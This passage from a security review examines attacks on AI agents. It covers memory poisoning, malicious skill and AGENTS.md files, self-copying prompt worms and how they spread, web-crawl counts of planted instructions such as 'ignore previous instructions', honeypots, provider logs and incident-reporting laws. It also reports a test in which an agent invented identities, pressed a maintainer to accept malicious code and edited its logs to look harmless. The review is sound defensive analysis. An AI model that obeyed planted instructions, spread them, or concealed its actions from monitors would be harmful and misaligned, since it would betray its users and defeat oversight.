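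Pulipaka and colleagues tested newer models, using documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to deliver 700 notes that an attacker might want stored. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence later actions, so the weakness varies widely between models. In complete runs with a separate memory program, the attack produced the intended conversational behaviour 41.0% to 73.9% of the time. The paper also gives a range of 60–89% for agent tasks, but the abstract defines the figure as the share of retrieved notes that led to the intended action and the introduction defines it as the share of notes retrieved, so the figures for complete runs are safer to quote.

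An agent's vulnerability also depends on the design of its memory. *MemoryDojo* plants one instruction in one tool result and then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks, over 155 runs of several sessions each. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the attack to each system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%.

### What limits on memory can do

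*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing a lot and retrieving it readily helps an agent with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Timing may be one reason, because when a separate program writes the agent's notes, a check on the agent's actions during the first session may detect nothing wrong.

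The most useful limit is probably to store the source with every note and keep it when the system summarises or merges notes. The operator can then allow the system to use a note from an outside email when answering a question, but not as authorisation for a payment or a new forwarding address. Expiry dates shorten how long a false note can do harm, but they do little against someone who poisons a shared memory an hour before the victim uses it. Asking the user to approve each note would work for rare, important ones, but people stop reading approval prompts that appear often.

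### Harm without malicious code

ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* explains that a skill keeps its instructions in a file called SKILL.md. That file alone can do harm if, for example, a skill for preparing expense reports includes an instruction to send each finished report to an outside address "for validation". A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none, because the agent would send the report with its own mail tool and the user's permissions.

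Instruction files work in a similar way. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and follow its contents as standing instructions. People use it to explain how a project is organised or which tests to run.

An instruction can create a vulnerability even if nobody intended it to. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes a skill that told agents to run a software package that didn't exist. People had copied the skill into 237 repositories, mostly by duplicating the original project. An attacker could have registered the missing name and supplied any code they liked, but Aikido's researcher registered it first. After the initial burst of downloads from automated scanners, which every new package gets, one to four downloads a day continued. The researcher attributes these to agents following the skill, but a few developers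 typing the command themselves would produce the same numbers. The downloads are therefore weak evidence about agents, though an attacker could have exploited the missing name in either case.

### The four OpenClaw incidents

MITRE's report appeared on 9 February 2026, six days after the last of the four incidents it covers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
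| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read stored credentials and took over an agent's container (its isolated environment) through the chat window | Research on exposed systems | An ordinary configuration mistake, followed by normal use of the agent |
| 26 January | Researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on ClawdHub, a public registry of skills. It could lead to arbitrary code running on the user's computer | Demonstration | The agent obeys the skill; ordinary flaws in a programming interface made the skill look popular |
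| 1 February | A researcher found that one click on a crafted link could give an attacker control of the agent's settings and then of the computer | Research finding, CVE-2026-25253 | An ordinary web flaw, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page sends commands through the victim's browser |
| 3 February | The security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script, which added lasting instructions to its future system prompts | Demonstration | Indirect prompt injection |

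MITRE calls all four "incidents", but researchers were behind each one, and the summaries identify no criminal or harmed user. The link attack would fail the first of the three questions for identifying a new class, since the attacker's page changes the settings without the model's help. The agent does increase what the attacker gains, because anyone who controls the settings can turn off the requests for confirmation and run commands outside the container.

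The poisoned skill and the HiddenLayer attack do depend on the model. They also show how loaded text and memory combine. According to MITRE, OpenClaw's skills ran with all of the agent's privileges and could write directly to its memory. Uninstalling a skill therefore wouldn't necessarily remove what it had written there.

The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE cites this figure to show how someone can exploit flaws in a programming interface to create false trust, so it shouldn't be read as 4,000 victims. Levi, in *clawhub supply chain attack*, reports finding nine malicious skills from a single attacker on the same registry on 1 February. They had about 6,880 downloads between them, a figure that needs the same caution. This is one researcher's account of his own discovery, but unlike in MITRE's four cases, someone other than a researcher had published the skills.

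### A file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security said it had found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for an AI agent to install a malicious package and steal session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

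The file contained directions for getting malicious code, but not the code itself. Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there and assumes that a compromised website made the browser save it. The method worked on Codex and Claude Code in the company's own tests. The company sees nothing for the suppliers of these agents to patch, since the agents are supposed to follow such files. It advises users to keep agents from starting in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they didn't write.

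This seems to be a case of real-world use, though the only evidence is one vendor's account of one machine. NVIDIA's security testers had earlier found a different route, also in Codex, in which a malicious software package planted the AGENTS.md instructions. An attacker with such a package can already run code, and the planted file also lets them influence the agent.

### What "flagged" means in a scan of 542,207 components

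OX Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from the package registries npm and PyPI and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found prompt injection or harmful tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged and 26% of the skills it flagged. It also found code that runs on installation or import in 16% of the flagged servers, but in none of the flagged skills.

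These are shares of the components that OX had already judged suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are malicious. The article doesn't give the number flagged, so readers can't calculate the overall rate. OX also reports that 44% of skills, apparently again of those it flagged, contained instructions for agents to send data out. Such instructions are a reasonable warning sign, but a harmless skill for posting weekly reports would also contain them.

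Another vendor's study shows how far a first count can shrink. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched the code of about 19,000 MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed those that were obviously made up, leaving just over 15,000. Trend Micro then drew a random sample of 2,287, and a third agent, built on a different model, upheld 438 of them (19%), which people then checked by hand. Trend Micro was looking for accidental flaws and OX for suspicious components, so the 19% can't be applied to OX's figures. The drop is still a good reason to ask any vendor how many of its flags a person has confirmed.

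OX found no code that runs on installation in any of the flagged skills, and this may be its most informative result. A company that screens new components only for such code would have missed every one of these skills.

### What limits on components can do

SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* lists the safeguards that npm acquired over 15 years, including compulsory two-factor login for the most popular packages, digital signatures and proof of where a package was built. Its claim that the agent ecosystem has none of them is slightly overstated. Many MCP servers and skills are distributed through npm and PyPI, where they inherit old weaknesses such as hijacked publisher accounts (Nesbitt, 2026, *package security problems for ai agents*). Presumably they inherit the old safeguards too. Even a signed skill may tell the agent to send out the user's files, because a signature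 only proves who published the skill and that nobody has changed it since.

Automatically scanning the text of skills helps somewhat. Hermes Agent, a competitor of OpenClaw, checks skills against more than 65 rules before installing them. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this scan blocked their original malicious skills every time, but reworded versions passed. The complete attack then succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill-based attack on OpenClaw with the same model.

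The remaining limits don't depend on recognising bad text. An operator can read all of a skill and approve only that version, as with tool descriptions, and give the skill only the tools it needs. It also makes sense to stop skills from writing to the agent's memory or instruction files, so that removing a skill removes its influence.

### How an instruction copies itself

A self-spreading prompt is an instruction for the model to repeat that same instruction in its output. If another agent reads the output and obeys, the cycle repeats. Greshake and colleagues warned of email worms in 2023, but they tried the idea only on a mock mail system, typing its replies into the conversation by hand.

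Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a fuller version called Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. Their prompt has three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and a harmful task, such as adding private details from other emails. An email assistant automatically stores the message containing the prompt. When the user later answers someone else, the assistant may retrieve the message as background, follow the prompt and copy it into the new email. If the recipient has a similar assistant, it stores that copy without the recipient clicking on anything.

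To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers ran this on an assistant they had written themselves, using old emails from the energy company Enron. The worm compromised a new assistant about once for every five emails generated. They also built a filter that looks for suspicious overlap between the model's input and output. It caught every worm in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Such a filter would presumably have much less to match if a worm passed on a link to its instructions instead of the text itself.

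Agent Smith (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and put one adversarial image into one agent's album. In each chat, the agent asking the question picked an image from its album and shared it with the other agent, which saved it. The adversarial image was designed to be picked whatever the agent planned to talk about. Within 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents carried it and gave harmful answers.

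The million agents all ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so the picture had to work on only that model. Adversarial pictures made for one model rarely work on others, so agents running a mix of models would probably have been much harder to infect. The simulation is better evidence of how quickly an attack spreads once it works on every agent than of how likely such an attack is.

### When an outbreak grows

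Whether a self-spreading prompt dies out or takes off depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects. This is the reproduction number, R:

> R = messages sent × share read by a susceptible agent × share obeyed

- **Messages sent** is how many copies one infected agent sends out before it stops or someone cleans it.
- **Share read by a susceptible agent** is the share of those copies that reach an agent which isn't yet infected and could be.
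- **Share obeyed** is how often such an agent follows the instruction and starts sending copies itself.

If each infected agent sends 10 messages, and susceptible agents read 60% of them and obey 10% of those they read, each infected agent infects an average of R = 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6 others. A hundred infected agents infect 60 others, those infect 36, and the outbreak ends with about 250 infected. If agents obey 20% of the messages they read, R is 1.2. The hundred infect 120, who infect 144, and the tenth generation has over 600. The outbreak grows whenever agents obey more than one in six of the messages they read, so a model that refuses 80% of the time would still let it grow.

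The formula assumes that the three factors stay the same from one generation to the next and that the copies keep working. In practice, colleagues tend to write to the same people, so later messages increasingly reach agents that are already infected, which slows the spread. An agent that posts to a large mailing list speeds it up. R is also an average, so a small outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1.

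Gu and colleagues derive a matching condition for their chats. If β is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner and γ is the chance per round that an infected agent recovers, the infection dies out when β ≤ 2γ. An agent asks the questions in half of its rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects β/(2γ) others. This number is R. With β at 0.8 and an average infection of ten rounds, R is 4. To stop the spread, agents would have to lose the picture within two and a half rounds on average. In the simulation they lost it only when newer pictures pushed it out of the album, so a short memory offers some defence.

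### The OpenClaw worm

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far, on isolated copies of OpenClaw. Their malicious prompt tells the agent to copy the prompt into AGENTS.md, which loads at every restart, and to pass it on in group chats. They counted a trial as successful if the prompt stayed in the file, the harmful task ran after a restart and the agent sent the prompt on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Spreading the prompt through a malicious skill worked best, with an 82% success rate.

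The paper's estimate of R from these rates is between 2.0 and 4.2. It assumes that every infected agent reaches five others per cycle, a number that was not measured, and it does not account for messages that no susceptible agent reads. A trial also allowed up to three attempts of eight turns each. Attacks on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on the first attempt 22% of the time. At that rate, R would be 0.66 if each infected agent had five contacts and 60% of them were susceptible.

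The 40% figure for Kimi-K2.5, however, understates how often the prompt spread, because it leaves out cases where agents refused to run the harmful task but still passed the prompt on. Kimi-K2.5 spread the prompt in 55% of trials.

The copies didn't always keep working either. When agents retyped the instruction, it became vaguer with each step, and chains averaged 3.0 of a possible five steps. Chains that passed along a skill averaged 4.8, because every agent installed the same file. The researchers acknowledge that a real network, with other traffic and people watching, would slow the spread.

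### Whether any of this has spread in real use

No published evidence confirms that a self-spreading prompt has moved between the agents of real users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a 2025 research project, spread between coding agents when one developer downloaded code that another's agent had infected, and its author built in a safety switch. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), also a research project, crosses from one agent product to another through stored files.

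Two other worms have been linked to AI, but neither is known to be a self-spreading prompt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. Its targets needn't run agents at all. Shai-Hulud is a real worm that spreads through software packages by stealing their publishers' credentials. OX Security wrote in a headline that it "evolves into MCP", but Shai-Hulud is known for spreading by running code. Reaching MCP software wouldn't make it a self-spreading prompt unless models were also obeying and repeating its text.

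### What limits on messages can do

Reducing any factor in R lowers R by the same proportion. In the example where 20% obey, cutting the messages from ten to five brings R from 1.2 back to 0.6, as halving obedience would. Ordinary software can cap how many messages an agent may send to new recipients, whatever the messages contain. The cap should count recipients, because one message can go to a group of a thousand. Agents can also ignore messages from strangers by default, which lowers the share read.

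Warnings are a less dependable way to make agents less obedient. Zhang and colleagues added security advice from the OpenClaw community to the agents' own instructions. The strictest version, which explicitly forbids changing configuration files at a stranger's request, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. Once the malicious text was in the same file as the warning, the model tended to give both equal weight.

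Blocking risky commands stopped the harmful tasks, but the prompt continued to spread at nearly the same rate. The spread stopped only when all the agent's tools ran in a sandbox, a temporary environment that the software discards after each session. This worked in all 180 trials because changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the sandbox. Useful changes to files inside it would disappear too, which may be partly why people leave it off. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on, though many were templates and such files may not be typical. The agent must also be unable to change the sandbox's settings, since the attacker in the one-click attack of 1 February escaped the sandbox by changing OpenClaw's settings.

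## Watching for attacks in real use

In an attack through planted text, someone puts an instruction where a model may read it, a model reads it, the model acts on it, and somebody may be harmed. Each source of evidence covers only some of these stages. A web search can find planted text but can't show whether an agent acted on it. A provider's logs can show that, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

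| Source | What it can detect | Typical delay | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Instructions on public pages | Weeks to more than a year | Private mail, pages behind a login, whether a model obeyed |
| Decoy systems | Attackers who contact the decoy, and their methods | Minutes for the operator, months for everyone else | Attacks aimed elsewhere and, usually, whether the attack would have worked |
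| Providers' logs | What a model read and did | Seconds to months | Anything the provider didn't record, and systems that others run |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that outsiders find within the bounty's rules | Weeks to months, if the flaw becomes public at all | Criminal use, and flaws outside the rules |
| Private disclosure | Flaws, and occasionally attacks, that a finder reports to the supplier | Days to months | Whatever the finder or the supplier keeps secret |
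| Legally required reports | Serious harm | Days for the regulator, a year or more for the public | Most near misses and most ordinary data theft |

The delays are rough estimates, drawn partly from the cases below.

A web crawl can show whether people plant instructions on websites, but a company needs its own logs to learn whether its agent followed any. Bounties and private disclosure are better for learning which attack may come next. Finding nothing means little if the attack couldn't have appeared in that source. For instance, nobody has published evidence of a prompt spreading between real users' email assistants, but a web crawl couldn't have found one because it doesn't cover email.

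### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from papers and reports, then swapped in synonyms to get 3,963 search phrases. They used an algorithm that checks a page for all the phrases in one pass, because searching for each one separately would have taken far too long. The search found 27,860 candidates.

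Many candidates came from tutorials, news articles and code samples about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the candidates, partly by labelling similar cases as a group, and kept only those whose text worked as an instruction to a model. They confirmed 12,075 injections, or 43% of the candidates, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The 43% figure overstates how accurate phrase searching is. At least 5,408 of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that a browser doesn't display. The researchers accepted every header match automatically because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That seems reasonable, but only about 30% of the other candidates were confirmed. A similar search of page text would probably produce about seven false alarms in every ten matches.

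The prevalence follows from the page count:

> 9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008, or about 8 pages per million

An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every four months. About 11 hosts per million are affected. It makes sense to track both pages and hosts, because the average affected host had 34 affected pages, and one operator can add thousands more overnight by adding a line to a site's standard header.

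Khodayari and colleagues present their count as a minimum because they could find only the wording they searched for. The count is also a poor measure of the danger to any particular person, since an attacker targeting someone can email them.

### Who plants the instructions, and why

Website operators had planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in content that third parties had supplied to platforms, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Attacks through comments and other user posts, such as a stranger's comment on the museum's page, do happen, but they made up only 1.8% of the injections in this archive.

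To learn more about the wording, the researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The study's figures below come from this combined set unless stated otherwise.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
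| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this profile |
| Reveal AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues classify the first purpose as offensive and the second as defensive, but that division is doubtful because at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both rows. Many of the instructions to produce nonsense probably come from site owners who want to stop AI companies from collecting their content.

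Data theft, the main danger in the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, hardly appears. Of the 13 cases, nine were requests for the system prompt and only four were for other secrets.

The wording of the injections is repetitive. The researchers grouped near-identical texts into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, accounted for 3,504 injections, while 144 templates appeared only once. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, and a header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017. The similar counts suggest that one operator or one piece of software is responsible for both, in which case half the hosts in the set may result from a single decision.

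### How long they last and whether they work

The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the relevant time, 93.1% already had an injection three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier.

These percentages measure how old the injections were, not how long they will last. A single snapshot is also more likely to catch an injection that stays up for years than one that disappears after a day. A monthly crawl will probably miss an instruction that a criminal puts up for one afternoon.

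In January 2026 the researchers rechecked 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements and found that 1,583 (34%) were gone. Some sites may have removed the text, while others may have sent the researchers' automated browser a different page.

To test whether the injections worked, they picked 100 with different wording, gave the pages to 13 models in four forms, and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 trials.

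| What the model received | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, headers included | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 8% of trials with plain text, while closed-source models did so in 0.6% of all their trials. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps because it lets the model detect that somebody hid the text. The low rate for full responses is less reassuring because many of them were too long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

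I would not read 1.6% as the chance that an agent obeys an injection it finds on the web. The sample includes each wording once, no matter how many pages contain it. Only the full response includes headers, so any header injections in the sample were presumably missing from the other three forms. The models also had no tools, so the trials can't show whether an altered summary would have led to a harmful action.

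### Google's scan of the same archive

In April 2026 Google published its own search of Common Crawl, with three filtering stages. Software first looked for known phrases. Google then used its model Gemini to assess what the text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

The second stage saves a lot of reading, but it relies on a language model to judge text written to mislead language models. If the human reviewers saw only what Gemini passed on, an injection that got Gemini to label it harmless would have been missed. A team can check for this by having people read a random sample of the rejected pages.

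Google found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and instructions intended to keep AI agents away, including one that sent agents to a page that never stops loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues also found very little theft. But both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases and would have missed the same things, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent sources.

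Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no base count, which makes the rise hard to interpret. The number of cases could have risen from 2,500 to 3,300, or from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance or the work of one person. Google also puts each monthly edition of the archive at 2 to 3 billion pages, so the larger editions could contain 50% more cases even if the cases were no more common. A monthly rate per million pages would account for these differences in size, and Google could publish it without revealing anything useful to attackers.

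### What a phrase search misses

A search for known attack phrases would have missed most of the serious attacks described so far. The EchoLeak email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI. The false Sentry report read like advice on fixing a bug. In agent data injection, the attacker forges a sender or a record of a completed check, so the text may contain no instruction. Such a search also misses corrupted data in general, because a false price or telephone number looks like a real one.

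Both Common Crawl studies also searched only text, so they could not find instructions inside pictures, including those that appear only after a product shrinks the picture. A site can also recognise an AI agent and send it a malicious page, while the crawler receives and archives a harmless one.

A team could catch more attacks by running text recognition on images and by loading a sample of pages with a real agent to compare what the agent receives with what the crawler archived. It could also search for hidden text whatever the wording, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 87% of injections were invisible to people. This search would produce many false alarms, because websites also hide legitimate text, such as menus and descriptions for blind users.

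Adding to the phrase list can make injections seem to be increasing when the team is only detecting more of them. To check, the team has to run the new list on the old archive as well.

### Examples from security companies

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for four common phrases. One instructs an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal and lists the steps. Another instructs it to delete what seems to be a folder of backups, and a third requests a secret API key.

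These examples show that somebody is already writing instructions for agents that can make payments or run commands, but not that any agent followed them. Sewani describes every case as ending in a real-world action, but the post documents no such action. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, which is a reason to separate its observations from its conclusions.

Some of the ten also look milder than Sewani suggests. One site asks AI assistants to credit its author and to keep adding the word "cows". Another cites copyright to stop AI systems from answering questions about the page, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Sewani treats this as a denial-of-service attack, but it could just as well be a joke by an owner who doesn't want AI summaries. A third injection sends readers to the site's own address and ends with "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the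 same ending on 359 pages of a single host, which may be the same site.

Sewani takes shared wording as a sign of organised tools, but copying from a blog post or a joke on social media would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The clearest criminal example comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments also contained hidden text for AI systems that review advertisements. The text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The example is clear because the scammer had an obvious motive and targeted a specific kind of system. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed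 case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker.

Unit 42 rates the severity of injections by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which ones succeed. A clumsy instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if every current model ignores it. Anyone who copies these ratings into a tracker should record them as attacker intent, in a separate column from effect.

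### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, put online to see who attacks it. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built one that imitates Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, and people sometimes leave it open to the internet by mistake.

The researchers ran four copies, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, for 84 days up to 20 September 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions were only queries about which models or version the system offered, some of them from legitimate services that catalogue the internet. Most of the prompts were simple sums or requests to repeat a word, probably to check that a model was there.

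A smaller group of visitors went further. Some tried to read password files by entering a file path where the program expected a model name. Others tried to run cryptocurrency-mining software, or to create models instructed to beg users for Bitcoin. A few offered tools for reading and writing files to the supposed model, which suggests they hoped to use it as an agent.

Many of these attacks would not qualify as a new class under the first of the three questions, because they exploit the software around a model and don't need the model. The decoy sent prepared replies instead of running a model. That kept it cheap and safe, but Elzer and colleagues can't say whether any of the prompt attacks would have worked.

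Request totals from a decoy can also mislead. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single copy of the decoy, more than a fifth of everything recorded. Without that address, the threat would have looked much smaller, even though the number of attackers would have been almost the same. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four copies, so anyone who runs a single decoy will miss most of what the others would record.

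Other decoys are designed to detect AI agents among the attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up a decoy server with planted instructions that a language model might obey but a person or a simple script would not. They also measured how quickly attackers replied. They recorded 800,000 attempts and six possible AI agents in the first few weeks. A later version of the study, covering about three months, reported 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, or about one in a million. AI systems have changed greatly since then, so this rate is better used as a starting point than as a current estimate.

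Newer models are also more likely to reject planted instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach. Its decoy withholds something valuable, such as a set of passwords, until the visitor writes a short explanation for the request. Models differ in how they write, and in a laboratory test where the researchers ran the attackers themselves, they identified which of 15 models had written the explanation with about 90% accuracy.

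An attacker may also spot the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognised common decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. If a decoy records few or no attacks, capable attackers may therefore be avoiding it.

None of these decoys would catch someone who plants an instruction in an email to a real company. To detect this kind of attack, an operator can put a fake password among the data its agent can read and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. The alarm would show that something had leaked, but the operator would still need logs to find out how.

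### Providers' logs

Unlike outsiders, the companies that run AI systems can see the text that reached the model, the action that followed and the account it affected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the usual monitoring setup. Fast filters check inputs and outputs as the model runs, slower classifiers recheck anything suspicious, and the companies periodically review the logs for patterns that a single conversation wouldn't reveal.

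Automatic checks don't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This is a good reason to give users an easy way to report odd behaviour, although the figure covers production incidents in general and isn't the share of attacks that monitoring misses.

When an employer uses a hosted agent, a theft like ShadowLeak may leave traces only in the provider's logs and none on the employer's own systems. The employer should therefore find out in advance which records the provider keeps, how long it keeps them, and whether it will share them after an attack.

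The most useful record for an investigation is the complete input for each run of the model, with the source of every part. This should include tool descriptions, stored notes, loaded skills, and pictures in the form the model received them. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep a history of changes to permissions, safeguards and approvals. These records can include a copy of a user's private mail, so storing them puts privacy at risk and gives thieves a new target. Deleting them sooner reduces that risk, but investigators may then lose evidence they need, such as a note from March that led to a payment in April.

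Ordinary monitoring is also worth keeping. Scientific American describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent was the attacker here rather than the target, but the incident shows why an agent shouldn't be able to change the logs of its actions.

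### Bug bounties and private disclosure

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws covered by its published rules. Google runs one for its AI products, and Huntr runs one for open-source AI software. In private disclosure, which needs no such programme, the finder tells the supplier, allows time for a fix and then usually publishes the flaw.

Both routes can reveal a flaw before any criminal uses it, which crawls and decoys can't guarantee. But they show what a skilled person managed to do, so a rising number of reports may only mean that more people are looking or that rewards have gone up. The rules also affect what researchers look for. If a bounty pays for reports of data theft but not of misleading answers, researchers will mostly report data theft.

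The delay between report and publication varies a great deal. The public heard about EchoLeak about five months after Aim Labs reported it, but Tenet gave Sentry only six days. Agent data injection was made public without a known fix. A month with many publications may therefore not have had many discoveries. A tracker should record the report, fix and publication dates separately, and sort by report date where it is known.

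Some reports never become public, because the supplier rejects them or fixes the flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. The flaw in Transformers might have stayed secret too if the Zero Day Initiative hadn't published it.

Disclosure is much more informative when the supplier then searches its old logs for signs of the same attack. Microsoft, for example, said it knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak. Such a statement is most useful when the supplier also says how far back its logs go and what it searched for.

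### Reports required by law

The AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require some companies to report serious events, but they define those events narrowly. The table shows the rules as of October 2026.

| Law | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
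| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
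| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | The state | 72 hours, according to the governor's office when she signed the act | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU act, a serious incident is a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition mostly excludes near misses.

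Article 73 sets the precise deadlines, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, the most relevant part of the act is Article 55, which covers only providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The law uses "catastrophic"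 only for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own thresholds, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

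Little of this will reach the public quickly. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. New York's governor promised annual reports from a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The EU act requires authorities to protect confidential business information they receive, and Article 73 doesn't require them to publish each report. Public incident databases will therefore still depend mostly on news coverage and voluntary submissions.

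Hardly any of the attacks described so far would have triggered these duties. A stolen mailbox, for example, isn't one of California's four events. The recruiter's CV tool comes closer, because the EU act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. From December 2027, a planted line that made honest applicants lose interviews might count as a serious incident if the result breached EU rules on equal treatment.

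In Europe, a regulator is more likely to hear about a hijacked agent through data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty applies whether or not a model was involved, so the report may describe which data leaked without mentioning that an AI agent sent it.

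## Counting vulnerabilities and incidents over time

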